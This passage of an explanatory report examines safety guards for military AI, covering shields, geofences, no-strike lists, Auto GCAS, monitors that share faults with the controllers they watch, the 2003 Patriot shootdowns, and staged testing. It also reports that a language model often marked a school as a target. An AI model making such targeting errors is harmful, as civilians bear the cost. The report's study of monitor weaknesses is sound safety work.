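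Shielding is a similar method for systems that choose among separate actions. Suppose a drone uses one unit of battery per kilometre and is 4 kilometres from its base with 5 units left. Flying another kilometre outwards would leave it 5 kilometres away with 4 units, so the shield removes that option before the learned planner chooses. Engineers can compute the permitted actions for every combination of distance and charge before the flight. They can also use the shield during training, so the planner learns by trial and error without losing drones. But unless training penalises blocked choices, the planner may never learn to avoid them, which would make it dangerous without the shield.

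### Fences, lists and second sensors

Many useful guards are simpler. A geofence is a stored boundary that a vehicle may not cross, and it needs the same look-ahead as the truck's monitor. A fixed-wing drone flying at 50 metres per second, with a sideways acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, has a turning radius of 250 metres. If it flies straight at the boundary, it must start turning at least 250 metres away, plus an allowance for error in its measured position. False satellite navigation signals could make that error several kilometres, so a drone in a war needs another way to check its position. In April 2026 the US Air Force tested rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users, as EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports.

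A no-strike list contains the coordinates of hospitals, schools and other protected places. Software can compare each proposed aim point with the list and block any that is too close, allowing for the weapon's blast and aiming error. This check doesn't depend on how the model interprets the image, so it would work well for the school in Minab that Claude Opus 5.5 often marked as a target, provided that the school was on the list.

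A no-strike list can be wrong, or it can fail to reach the crew or system that needs it. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the databases that should have prevented the attack still had the embassy at its old address. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but US Central Command found that the crew had taken off without the list. An automatic check would also have failed if nobody had loaded the data. A list of buildings also doesn't cover moving vehicles such as ambulances.

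A third guard requires a second sensor to confirm a target. In the earlier example of missile launchers, this raised the share of correct alarms from 9% to 64% but reduced the number of launchers found from about 48 to 45. That trade-off is good before a strike but may be bad for a ship under attack. If each of two sensors detects 90% of incoming missiles and their errors are unrelated, a rule that requires both would miss 19 missiles in 100, compared with 10 for a single sensor.

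### Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance

The best evidence that such rules work in combat aircraft comes from the US Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. Its software uses the aircraft's position and speed to continually predict the path of an emergency recovery, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, when the path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

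In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g, and his F-16 went into a dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Published counts of the aircraft and pilots saved by Auto GCAS differ slightly. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. In 2022 the US Air Force counted 12 F-16s and three F-22s, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) still used that total in November 2025. Adding the three F-22s and their pilots to Lockheed's count gives 15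 aircraft and 16 pilots.

Lockheed accepts only one of the three F-22 cases, which would reduce the total to 13 aircraft and 14 pilots. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* explains that it is harder to tell whether an activation prevented a crash in the F-22, because the jet has a cruder version of the software in which the pilot sets a fixed minimum altitude. In the 2016 case, the software only sounded a warning and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself.

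Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of Auto GCAS put doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety margin for low flying or turn the system off.

The order makes sense because an unnecessary recovery, or nuisance activation, can ruin an attack run or frighten a pilot. Fear of such activations was part of why pilots at first resisted the system, according to a profile by the Service to America Medals. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. If half the pilots switched off a system that could prevent 98% of crashes, it would prevent only about half of them, fewer than a system that could prevent 80% and stayed on.

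False activations are also hard to avoid because a monitor makes so many checks. One that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks per flight hour. Even with a false-alarm rate of one in a million checks, it would take control needlessly about once every 28 flight hours.

The designers needed to define "too early", so in a 1995 study pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers measured how much time was left at each recovery before it would have been too late. They concluded that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds left was not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. The software therefore has to begin its manoeuvre in the last 1.5 seconds before it is too late. In a dive that loses 200 metres of height per second, the aircraft descends about 300 metres in that time.

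Before the system entered service, the Air Force Research Laboratory recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If the recoveries were independent, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.18%. They were probably not fully independent, since many took place on the same flight.

Other forces are adopting the idea. The US Navy and Marine Corps tested a version for older F/A-18s, including 16 flights to check for false activations, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025). Even if none of the 16 flights had a false activation, this would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 17% of flights would have one. Briggs (2026) nevertheless describes the system as ready in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*. The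 Navy also plans to install Auto GCAS on newer jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. In December 2026 Israel signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to install a similar system on its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

The record is strong evidence for the monitor and the backup, but the main controller in these aircraft is a human pilot, who rarely needs rescuing. Suppose a recovery fails once in 1,000 times. If a pilot needs a recovery every 100,000 flight hours, the aircraft will crash from this cause once in 100 million hours. With the same safety system, a learned controller that needed a recovery every ten hours would crash once in 10,000 hours. Hobbs and colleagues therefore warn that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

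### When the monitor shares the fault

The monitor also misses some dangers. If a learned controller issues one unsafe command per 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 99% of them, one gets through every 100,000 hours. This figure assumes the monitor is equally good at catching every kind of unsafe command.

Suppose instead that a tenth of the unsafe commands result from faulty perception that the monitor shares. For example, the truck's camera system may mistake a grey wall in fog for open road. If the monitor takes its distance from the same camera system, it will calculate that the truck has plenty of room. It misses all of these commands and still catches 99% of the others. The rate at which unsafe commands get through is

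r × (s + (1 − s) × (1 − c))

where r is the rate of unsafe commands, s is the share caused by the common fault and c is the share of the others that the monitor catches. With r = 0.001 per hour, s = 0.1 and c = 0.99, this is 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109 per hour, or one in about 9,200 hours. The common fault has made the system almost 11 times less safe than the first calculation suggested.

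| Share of unsafe commands with a common fault | Hours per unsafe command that gets through, if the monitor catches 99% of the others | The same, if it catches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 91,000 |
| 10% | 9,200 | 9,900 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If a tenth of the unsafe commands come from faults that also affect the monitor, cutting the monitor's misses among the other commands by a factor of ten lengthens the average time between missed unsafe commands by only 8%. Halving the share that come from shared faults, to 5%, lengthens it by about 80%, to 16,800 hours. An engineer with money for one improvement should therefore usually give the monitor its own sensor, such as a radar that measures the distance to the wall. Some causes may still affect both sensors, such as a blow that knocks the radar and the camera out of line.

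Tests can easily hide this problem. In many simulators, the monitor receives the truck's true distance from the wall, not the distance a camera would report. The monitor would catch 99% of unsafe commands in such a test, but only about 89% on the road. Engineers have to feed the same faulty images to both the network and the monitor to measure how often they fail together.

The National Academies describe the same difficulty for programs that enforce an operating envelope. A car designed only for good weather might use computer vision to check for fog. If the vision component makes mistakes, the car may keep driving in conditions where nobody has shown it to be safe.

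### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Fixed rules can misidentify objects, as happened with the American Patriot air-defence system. On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts that a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after identifying the jet as a ballistic missile.

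The Patriot's computer applied explicit criteria to radar tracks, so these were not failures of machine learning. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry criticised the criteria as too general because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. Engineers could have worked out beforehand that a friendly jet on a certain path would meet the criteria, but being able to predict what a rule will do helps only if somebody checks the cases that matter.

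The conditions also differed from those the planners expected. They had prepared for heavy missile attacks, which call for quick automatic reactions. In the first 30 days, according to the US Defense Science Board, the Patriots faced nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, which would be a very low error rate for most classifiers. But because there were so few real missiles, a large share of the Patriots' targets were friendly.

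Two independent checks could have saved the Tornado. Its transponder should have answered the battery's electronic request for identification, but either the transponder or the battery's receiver failed. A link to headquarters would have given the crew more information about the airspace, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The system was meant to have safeguards that drew on separate sources of information, but that night the crew had little besides the radar classification. In the F/A-18 case, the operator approved the recommendation to fire without independently examining the information.

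Simplex alone could not have solved this, because it needs a backup action that is safe whenever the monitor's result is uncertain. An F-16 that pulls up unnecessarily usually loses only a few seconds, but a Patriot crew that holds fire may die if the track is a missile. No fixed default protects both the battery and the aircraft, so the crew still needs a reliable way to distinguish missiles from aircraft.

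The US Army later restricted automatic fire. Crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This limit is sensible, but it has the common fault described above, because it relies on the computer's label. The computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile, so a rule that applies only to tracks labelled as aircraft would not by itself have protected either of them. A rule against firing automatically at anything on the route that allied aircraft use to return to base would have depended on position instead, but an enemy could have used that route to avoid automatic fire.

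### Hazards that rules can and cannot describe

A fixed rule can easily guard against a hazard if sensors can measure the hazard directly, engineers can predict how it will develop, and a safe response exists. The following examples differ mostly in whether they meet those conditions.

| Hazard | What the monitor measures | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the ground | Predicted path and stored terrain | Roll upright and climb |
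| Leaving a permitted area | Position and speed | Turn back or circle |
| Colliding with another aircraft in formation | Distance, for example at least 30 metres | Turn away |
| Striking a known hospital | Distance from the aim point to its coordinates | Withhold the weapon |
| Shooting down a friendly aircraft | Transponder replies, speed and path, none of them conclusive | Hold fire, which is dangerous if the track is a missile |
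| Shooting a civilian | Nothing that settles the question | Hold fire, which may endanger soldiers |

A fixed rule cannot directly enforce "do not fire if the person is a civilian", because no sensor can directly measure whether someone is a civilian. The National Academies note that nobody knows how to formally specify even that a picture contains a car. Doing so would require a test on millions of pixel values that gave the right answer for every car, in any light and from any angle, and engineers use machine learning because they cannot write such a test.

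Civilian status is even harder to determine, because it depends on facts that may not be in the camera image. Even a perfect description of the image would not settle whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep, or whether an enemy soldier is trying to surrender. The law protects a surrendering soldier too, although he is not a civilian.

A second learned classifier could monitor the first and catch some of its mistakes. If developers trained both on similar images, however, they would probably share many errors, and the monitor might add little, as the table of common faults shows. A classifier that used other information, such as intercepted radio traffic, would help more, but its output would still be an estimate with an error rate, not a fixed limit.

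Designers can sometimes reduce the risk to civilians with rules that do not require the weapon to identify them. A navy could allow a weapon to fire only inside an area of sea that it has closed to civilian ships, or only at objects faster than 400 metres per second, which excludes people, boats and airliners. It could also limit how many shots the weapon fires before a person has to authorise more. Each rule reduces how many civilians a wrong classification could kill, but the first depends on patrols to check that no fishing boats have entered the closed area. In a town, where soldiers and civilians use the same streets at the same speeds, a rule strict enough to protect civilians would stop the weapon from firing at all.

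## What does symbolic reasoning add to machine learning?

Symbolic reasoning, in which a program reasons over written facts and rules, can produce a plan of many steps and guarantee that each step obeys the rules. A fixed limit can stop an unsafe action but can't work out what to do instead. Symbolic reasoning can't guarantee that the facts are true, so it helps most in tasks such as logistics, where people already know most of the facts, and least where a camera has to supply them.

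### Strategic Computing and DART

In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme that cost about $1 billion. It relied heavily on symbolic AI and aimed to give each armed service its own autonomous systems. As Carchidi recounts, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman objected in 1984 that designers can't anticipate every circumstance a system will face. They expected such systems to act inappropriately in unforeseen situations and considered this a fundamental limit on reliability.

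The best-known success of the period was a program for a narrower task, helping to plan the transport of troops and equipment. A manager at the research company BBN proposed it when American forces began moving to Saudi Arabia in 1990. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) documented the program for DARPA. DART automatically checked whether a transport plan was feasible, so planners could revise it much faster. Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, said that DART repaid 30 years of the agency's spending on AI within months, though according to another account this took until 1995.

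DART's success doesn't refute the critics, because planners know a ship's capacity and sailing time beforehand and can correct a bad schedule before the ship leaves. A rule-based system used in battle often has neither the facts in advance nor the time to correct a mistake, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed.

### How a program checks a plan

Symbolic planners describe the world as a set of facts, s. Each action a has preconditions, pre(a), which must be true before it can happen. It also adds some facts, add(a), and removes others, del(a). The action is allowed if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it changes the state to

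s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

A plan is valid if each action is allowed when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal. Programs can treat quantities such as fuel in the same way, for example when a helicopter has fuel for 200 kilometres and must supply two outposts and return.

| Proposed step | Distance | Fuel left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fly from base to outpost A and unload | 90 km | 110 km |
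| Fly on to outpost B and unload | 60 km | 50 km |
| Return to base | 80 km | Not enough |

A checker rejects the third step and reports that the step needs 80 kilometres of fuel when only 50 remain. Whoever wrote the plan can then add a refuelling stop at B.

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps, but checking one sequence means checking only 20 actions. This is a reason to let a language model propose plans and have a small program accept or reject them.

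### A language model proposes, a checker decides

*SAGE* (2026) describes such a checker for a simulated household robot. The checker has about 250 hand-written lines and contains no language model. One rule requires the robot to find an object before opening it. When a plan breaks a rule, the checker sends the language model a short description of the violation, which led to more reliable corrections than general criticism did. *VeriPlan* (2025) applies the same idea to rules about time and order. Users confirm the rules and decide how strict each should be, and then a program called a model checker tests every state of the plan against them.

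*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a military version built at Zhengzhou University in China. Three language-model agents explore routes, assess the situation and coordinate the actions of several weapon platforms. A validator checks hard constraints, and the system retries steps that fail. The plan then runs in a combat simulator against an opponent that predicts where the most important platforms will move. The method improved mission success by 19.4% over a language model that wrote the whole plan in one step. Some of that improvement may come from using separate planning agents rather than from checking constraints.

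The simulated opponent matters because a plan can follow every rule about range and ammunition and still fail when the enemy reacts. Huang and colleagues found that their simulated opponent suppressed the attacking forces 31.8% more than a traditional rule-based validator did.

A language model can retry many times, but someone has to set a limit. *AeroEval* (2026), which tests AI-written drone missions, allows at most 15 refinements before it refers the mission to a person. Retrying also makes gaps in the checker more dangerous. Suppose a checker accepts every valid plan, but also 5% of invalid ones because it lacks some rules. If 90% of the proposed plans are valid, about 0.6% of the accepted plans are invalid, but if only 5% are valid, that share rises to 49%. Retrying until the checker accepts a plan doesn't lower these shares, so a model that proposes mostly invalid plans needs a much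 better checker.

In 2025, a US Air Force experiment called DASH-2 produced errors that such a checker could catch. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that software wrote ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while human staff wrote three in about 16 minutes. Some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle mistakes, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. A rule could reject an optical sensor under thick cloud, but only if somebody had thought to write it. According to Air University, one change to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

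In the next experiment, DASH-3, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48% of the plans that people wrote. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the scenario was outside the participants' usual training, that none of the tools was ready for operations, and that the company behind the best tool had reworked all the briefing data so that its software could read them. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* adds that staff introduced weather effects by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include them. The figures also compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. The result shows that software can plan very well from facts that people have prepared, but not how well it would plan from raw battlefield reports.

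### A search drone with a logical planner

In a second design, learned components turn sensor data into facts, and a symbolic planner uses those facts to decide what to do. DARPA has funded research on this design through its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme. DARPA (2022) said it started the programme because learned systems lack transparency and robustness, while symbolic systems can provide assurance but cope badly with real-world uncertainty.

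*NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) reports measured results from the programme. A simulated drone has five minutes to find particular cars, such as a red SUV, in a neighbourhood 500 metres square, and it must stay out of forbidden zones. The system works in three stages.

1. Neural networks find cars in the camera image and estimate their type and colour, and a depth sensor helps to locate them.
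2. A symbolic world model discards impossible detections, such as a car inside a wall. It combines repeated sightings of the same car by Bayes' rule.
3. A solver chooses which areas to search and for how long, and a path-finding program plots a route around obstacles and forbidden zones.

The drone found 61.8% of the cars, compared with 29.6% for the baseline. The baseline also used a symbolic planner, so this doesn't compare a hybrid system with a purely learned one. Tests with parts removed are more informative. Without the world model, the success rate fell to 40.3%. But when Cai and colleagues used the baseline's planner with their own perception software, the world model made almost no difference (36.3% against 36.2%), probably because their own planner had the drone view each car from more directions, which gave the world model more evidence to combine.

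About 40% of the targets in the drone's final reports were still wrong. That error rate might be good enough for a search whose results an analyst checks, but not for choosing what to attack. The system also received an accurate map and its exact position from the simulator.

*Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (2024) describes that simulator, which can add snow, fog and wind. ANSR was due to end with a live reconnaissance exercise, according to Space War's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023). Such an exercise would test the perception software much better, because simulated images differ from real ones. *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, Vanderbilt University's description of another research project, states that the claimed advantages "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples". The NEUSIS results are encouraging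 but too limited to change that judgement.

### Correct reasoning from wrong facts

In *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)*, Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues (2026) steer a simulated drone with a logic program and describe its decisions as guaranteed to be correct. One of the drone's tasks is to spray garden beds, and a rule forbids spraying when a person is too close. The simulator gave the program its facts directly. If the program relied on a real camera that failed to detect the person, the same logic would allow the drone to spray.

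The rules can also be wrong. In one example from Kimbrell and colleagues, a rule classifies a place as unsafe if it is both on fire and in a no-fly zone. They probably meant "or". As written, the rule doesn't classify a burning building outside a no-fly zone as unsafe. The mistake is visible in a single line, but a person has to review the rules to catch it.

The more facts a plan needs, the more likely it is that one of them is wrong, just as errors build up over many images of one item. A planner can reduce this risk by keeping probabilities instead of definite facts and by sending a drone to look again. The world model and planner in NEUSIS together do both.

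People can also corrupt the facts deliberately. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead, and that units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors. Even accurate counts would have been a poor measure of the enemy's determination to continue. A symbolic planner that used those figures could have produced a logical plan for victory even though the United States was losing the war.

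### Rules inside the training penalty

A third design uses rules while a network is being trained. Suppose a network examines satellite images and estimates, for each object, the probability that it is a tank and the probability that it is on open water. An engineer adds the rule that no tank is on open water. For one object, the network gives a 70% chance of a tank and a 60% chance of water. If the program treats these estimates as independent, the chance that they break the rule is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Training then adds the penalty

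−ln(1 − 0.42) = 0.54

and adjusts the network to reduce it. This works even on images that nobody has labelled, which is useful because labelled military images are scarce.

The penalty only discourages violations, so the network may still break the rule on a new image. To prevent this, the engineer can set the probability of the forbidden combination to zero and rescale the others.

| Combination | Before | After |
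|---|---|---|
| Tank on water | 42% | 0% |
| Tank on land | 28% | 48% |
| Something else on water | 18% | 31% |
| Something else on land | 12% | 21% |

The output now always satisfies the rule, but the most likely answer is "tank on land", which is wrong if the object is a barge. The rule also fails for amphibious tanks and tanks on ferries.

Logical reasoning can make training slow, because most solvers run on ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips that train neural networks. Skryagin, Ochs and colleagues (2024) present a method in *Thinking, Fast and Not So Slowly* that converts logic programs into neural networks that run on graphics chips. It outperformed older solvers on a selection of vision, language and navigation tasks. They note that neuro-symbolic systems still have to train on large datasets.

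### Can language models now plan without help?

For several years, planning tests strongly supported the case for hybrids. *PlanBench* (2022) includes Blocksworld, a test in which a model must list the moves that rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the Blocksworld problems. A later paper by the same researchers, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of 600 standard problems with three to five blocks.

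When the researchers replaced the familiar words with misleading ones, o1-preview's score fell to 52.8%. Carchidi describes the reworded version as having incomplete knowledge, but it contained the same information under different names. The researchers then wrote 110 harder problems for *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), and o1-preview solved only 23.6% of those that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a classical symbolic planner, solved all the standard and harder problems.

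Some newer language models can plan about as well as the best classical planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares the two on 360 new tasks, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 within a limit of 30 minutes per task.

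| Tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks (45) | 34 | 29 |
| Preparing and serving snacks (45) | 44 | 23 |
| Delivering packages by truck (45) | 30 | 33 |
| Directing exploration vehicles (45) | 16 | 31 |
| All eight kinds of task (360) | 245 | 234 |
| All eight, with names replaced by random strings (360) | 231 | 234 |

The classical planner was still better at deliveries and exploration vehicles, the two kinds of task that most resemble military logistics. Because the two systems have different strengths, using both would work better than using either alone. Together they solved at least 279 of the 360 tasks, counting the better score for each kind of task.

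Classical planners and language models also fail differently. A correctly built classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan, while a language model may return a plan that doesn't work, so Corrêa and colleagues passed every plan through a validator. They also note that classical planners run on one processor core and often finish within seconds, while the language models need large clusters of graphics chips. This could matter to a headquarters that has lost its link to a data centre.

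How much a symbolic planner helps depends on the language model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests a system in which language models translate a task into a formal language and a classical planner solves it. On PlanBench, the system raised GPT-5-mini's average score from 77% to 92%. It also greatly improved GPT-5.4's score, but Gemini-3-flash scored about 97% with or without it.

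### Would $1.5 billion be well spent?

Carchidi proposes that the US government spend $1.5 billion on neuro-symbolic research, including $200 million in the first year. The ANSR budgets for 2023 to 2026 in Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) total about $47 million. Carchidi argues that his proposed funding would complement the far larger private investment in machine learning. He adds that neural networks also seemed unlikely to succeed in the 1980s, when public money kept some of the research going. This is a good argument for funding an unproven approach, but it doesn't show that the government should spend about 32 times ANSR's budget.

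Critics can reply that people can't write down enough knowledge. Carchidi accepts that symbolic systems fail outside the knowledge they have been given, but *SAGE* describes writing rules for a new domain as a mechanical task, because an engineer only has to list what each action requires and changes. That is plausible for a supply depot, where "load" and "refuel" have clear meanings, but much less so for an order such as "secure the village". Language models could draft more of the rules, but people would still have to check them for errors like the one about burning buildings.

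Progress in language models weakens a different part of Carchidi's case. His report came out in March 2026 but relied on the 2024 tests of o1-preview to argue that improvements don't reliably carry over to harder problems of the same kind. The newer results contradict this for planning. He is still right that language models offer no guarantee, but a plan validator can guarantee that an accepted plan follows the stated rules without requiring a new kind of AI.

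Carchidi also argues that if engineers isolate a learned component so thoroughly that its errors don't matter, they lose most of its value. Propose-and-check systems are a good counterexample, because the language model does the difficult work of finding a plan and the checker only has to test it. The evidence therefore supports funding validators and rules for particular military tasks more strongly than it supports a large programme for neuro-symbolic AI in general.

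DARPA is continuing the research through a newer programme, CLARA. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists military planning among CLARA's example applications. DARPA (2026) told applicants that it very strongly prefers open data, which should let outsiders check the results.

### Do AI-written proofs make verified software cheaper?

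In 2026, AI systems wrote long mathematical proofs that passed a proof checker, a program that tests every logical step. Engineers can use the same kind of checker to prove that software meets a specification, a precise statement of what the software must do. This is another propose-and-check design. The AI system can make any number of mistakes while searching for a proof, because the checker rejects every faulty one.

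The main obstacle has been the amount of work needed to write proofs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that they had verified seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Design and programming took about two person-years, and the proof took about 20. A DARPA programme later put seL4 on an uncrewed helicopter. Hackers who had been given control of the helicopter's camera software could not get from there into the flight controls.

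If AI cut the work on such a proof tenfold, the total would fall from about 22 person-years to four. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make a large reduction plausible but don't measure it. Proving a theorem doesn't involve agreeing on what a weapon system should do, or updating the proof each time a contractor changes the code. To measure the saving, an armed force could have two teams verify the same flight software, one with AI and one without, and compare their hours.

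Proofs that took less effort to produce would be most useful for planners, plan checkers and runtime monitors, because engineers can specify exactly what these components should do. People would still have to review the specification and any data it relies on, such as a no-strike list.

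## How should a system move from low-stakes trials to high-stakes use?

By the 3/p rule explained earlier, an armed force has to run about 300 trials without a failure to show that a system fails in fewer than 1% of cases. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, 300 trials will produce about three failures on average. The same is true of any other rate p, because 3/p trials that each fail with probability p produce an average of three failures. Three mislabelled trucks on a training range waste a few minutes of an analyst's time, but three mistaken air strikes could kill dozens of people. Trials should therefore take place where failures do little harm, and a system should move to more dangerous work only as the evidence that it is reliable grows.

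Testers can limit each version to one failure by stopping the trial when it fails, but they then have to repair the system and start again, so failures still add up across versions. Cummings writes that the commercial drone industry benefited because the armed forces could absorb the risk and cost of early failures. Self-driving cars had only a few years of military development, and she argues that the public has borne much of the risk of testing them.

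### From the simulator to limited authority

The ship's radar classifier from the earlier examples could go through five stages.

| Stage | What happens to an output | What the stage can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | It affects only a simulated ship | Behaviour in many situations, including dangerous ones | Failures from causes missing in the simulator |
| Exercises | It affects a practice engagement | Effects of real radar, weather and crews | The behaviour of an enemy who ignores safety rules |
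| Shadow mode | The software records it, but nobody acts on it | Error rates on real traffic | What would have followed if someone had acted on it |
| Advisory use | The crew sees it and decides | How it changes the crew's decisions | How the classifier would do alone |
| Limited authority | The system acts on it within set limits | The consequences of its actions | Anything outside those limits |

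Simulations are easy to run, but somebody has to think of each kind of situation first. Designers of self-driving cars had not expected the false detections described earlier, and Cummings reports that they also failed to anticipate crashes that followed unexpected actions by other people, which made up 33% of the 2023 California crashes. In San Francisco that year, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise self-driving car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it, where it had no sensors. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers can now easily simulate that accident and run thousands of variations to check a repair, but they learned of the problem from a real accident.

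Exercises add real equipment, but both sides normally follow safety rules, so few exercises would include a pilot who endangers the other side's aircraft. A Russian pilot did this in 2023, flying very close to an American MQ-9 drone, dumping fuel on it and damaging its propeller. Cummings points out that the drone had no rules for protecting itself and that time delays kept its remote crew from intervening.

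Shadow mode tests the classifier in real conditions without the danger of acting on a wrong output, but peacetime traffic reveals only some kinds of error. Suppose the ship tracks 50,000 harmless aircraft in six months and the classifier labels none of them hostile. If the tracks are independent, this shows with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.006%. It doesn't show how often the classifier would miss a missile, because there were no missiles to detect. The navy has to measure that in exercises with target drones, and 40 targets without a miss would show, with the same confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 7%.

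Shadow mode also gives weaker evidence for a flight controller than for a classifier. If the software would have turned left but the pilot turned right, nobody learns what would have happened after the left turn. The pilot keeps bringing the aircraft back to ordinary positions, so the software never has to recover from its own mistakes. Herd and colleagues also accept evidence from components that act within a safety envelope that prevents their errors from doing harm.

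During advisory use, the system's outputs can influence the crew judgements that testers check them against. If the crew sees the label "hostile" before examining the track, it will probably agree with the system more often than it would have otherwise. Testers can ask the crew to record its own label before seeing the system's, at least for a random sample of tracks.

The limits in the last stage can be ordinary. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned flight test in which a neural network controls one of two aircraft flying in formation. The aircraft fly only in good visibility and between a minimum and a maximum altitude. The team plans every scenario and tries it in simulation beforehand, and a safety pilot can take over at any time. These limits also restrict what the team can learn from the test, so good results would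 not be evidence about flying in cloud.

### The X-62A, from 2020 to 2024

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme followed much of this sequence for dogfighting, in which fighter aircraft manoeuvre at close range to get into a firing position.

| Date | What the software flew | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Simulated F-16 | Other programs, then a human pilot in a simulator |
| December 2022 | X-62A, a modified F-16 | Simulated aircraft |
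| September 2023 | X-62A | F-16 with a human pilot |

The programme began with a feasibility study, the AlphaDogfight Trials. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes how eight companies entered programs in knockout tournaments. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. The program had exact information about its opponent's position, and it often won with head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in training. The result showed that a learned program could beat a skilled pilot in that simulator, but it did not show that the program could fly a real aircraft.

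DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported that the step to real flight took less than three years. The opponents and weapons were still simulated at first, so a bad manoeuvre could not cause a collision with another fighter. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager, said the first flights revealed no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations.

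The X-62A team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). When the aircraft began flying against a crewed F-16, it practised defensive manoeuvres before offensive ones, Edwards Air Force Base reports. FLYING Magazine's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the software off, but they never had to during the dogfights.

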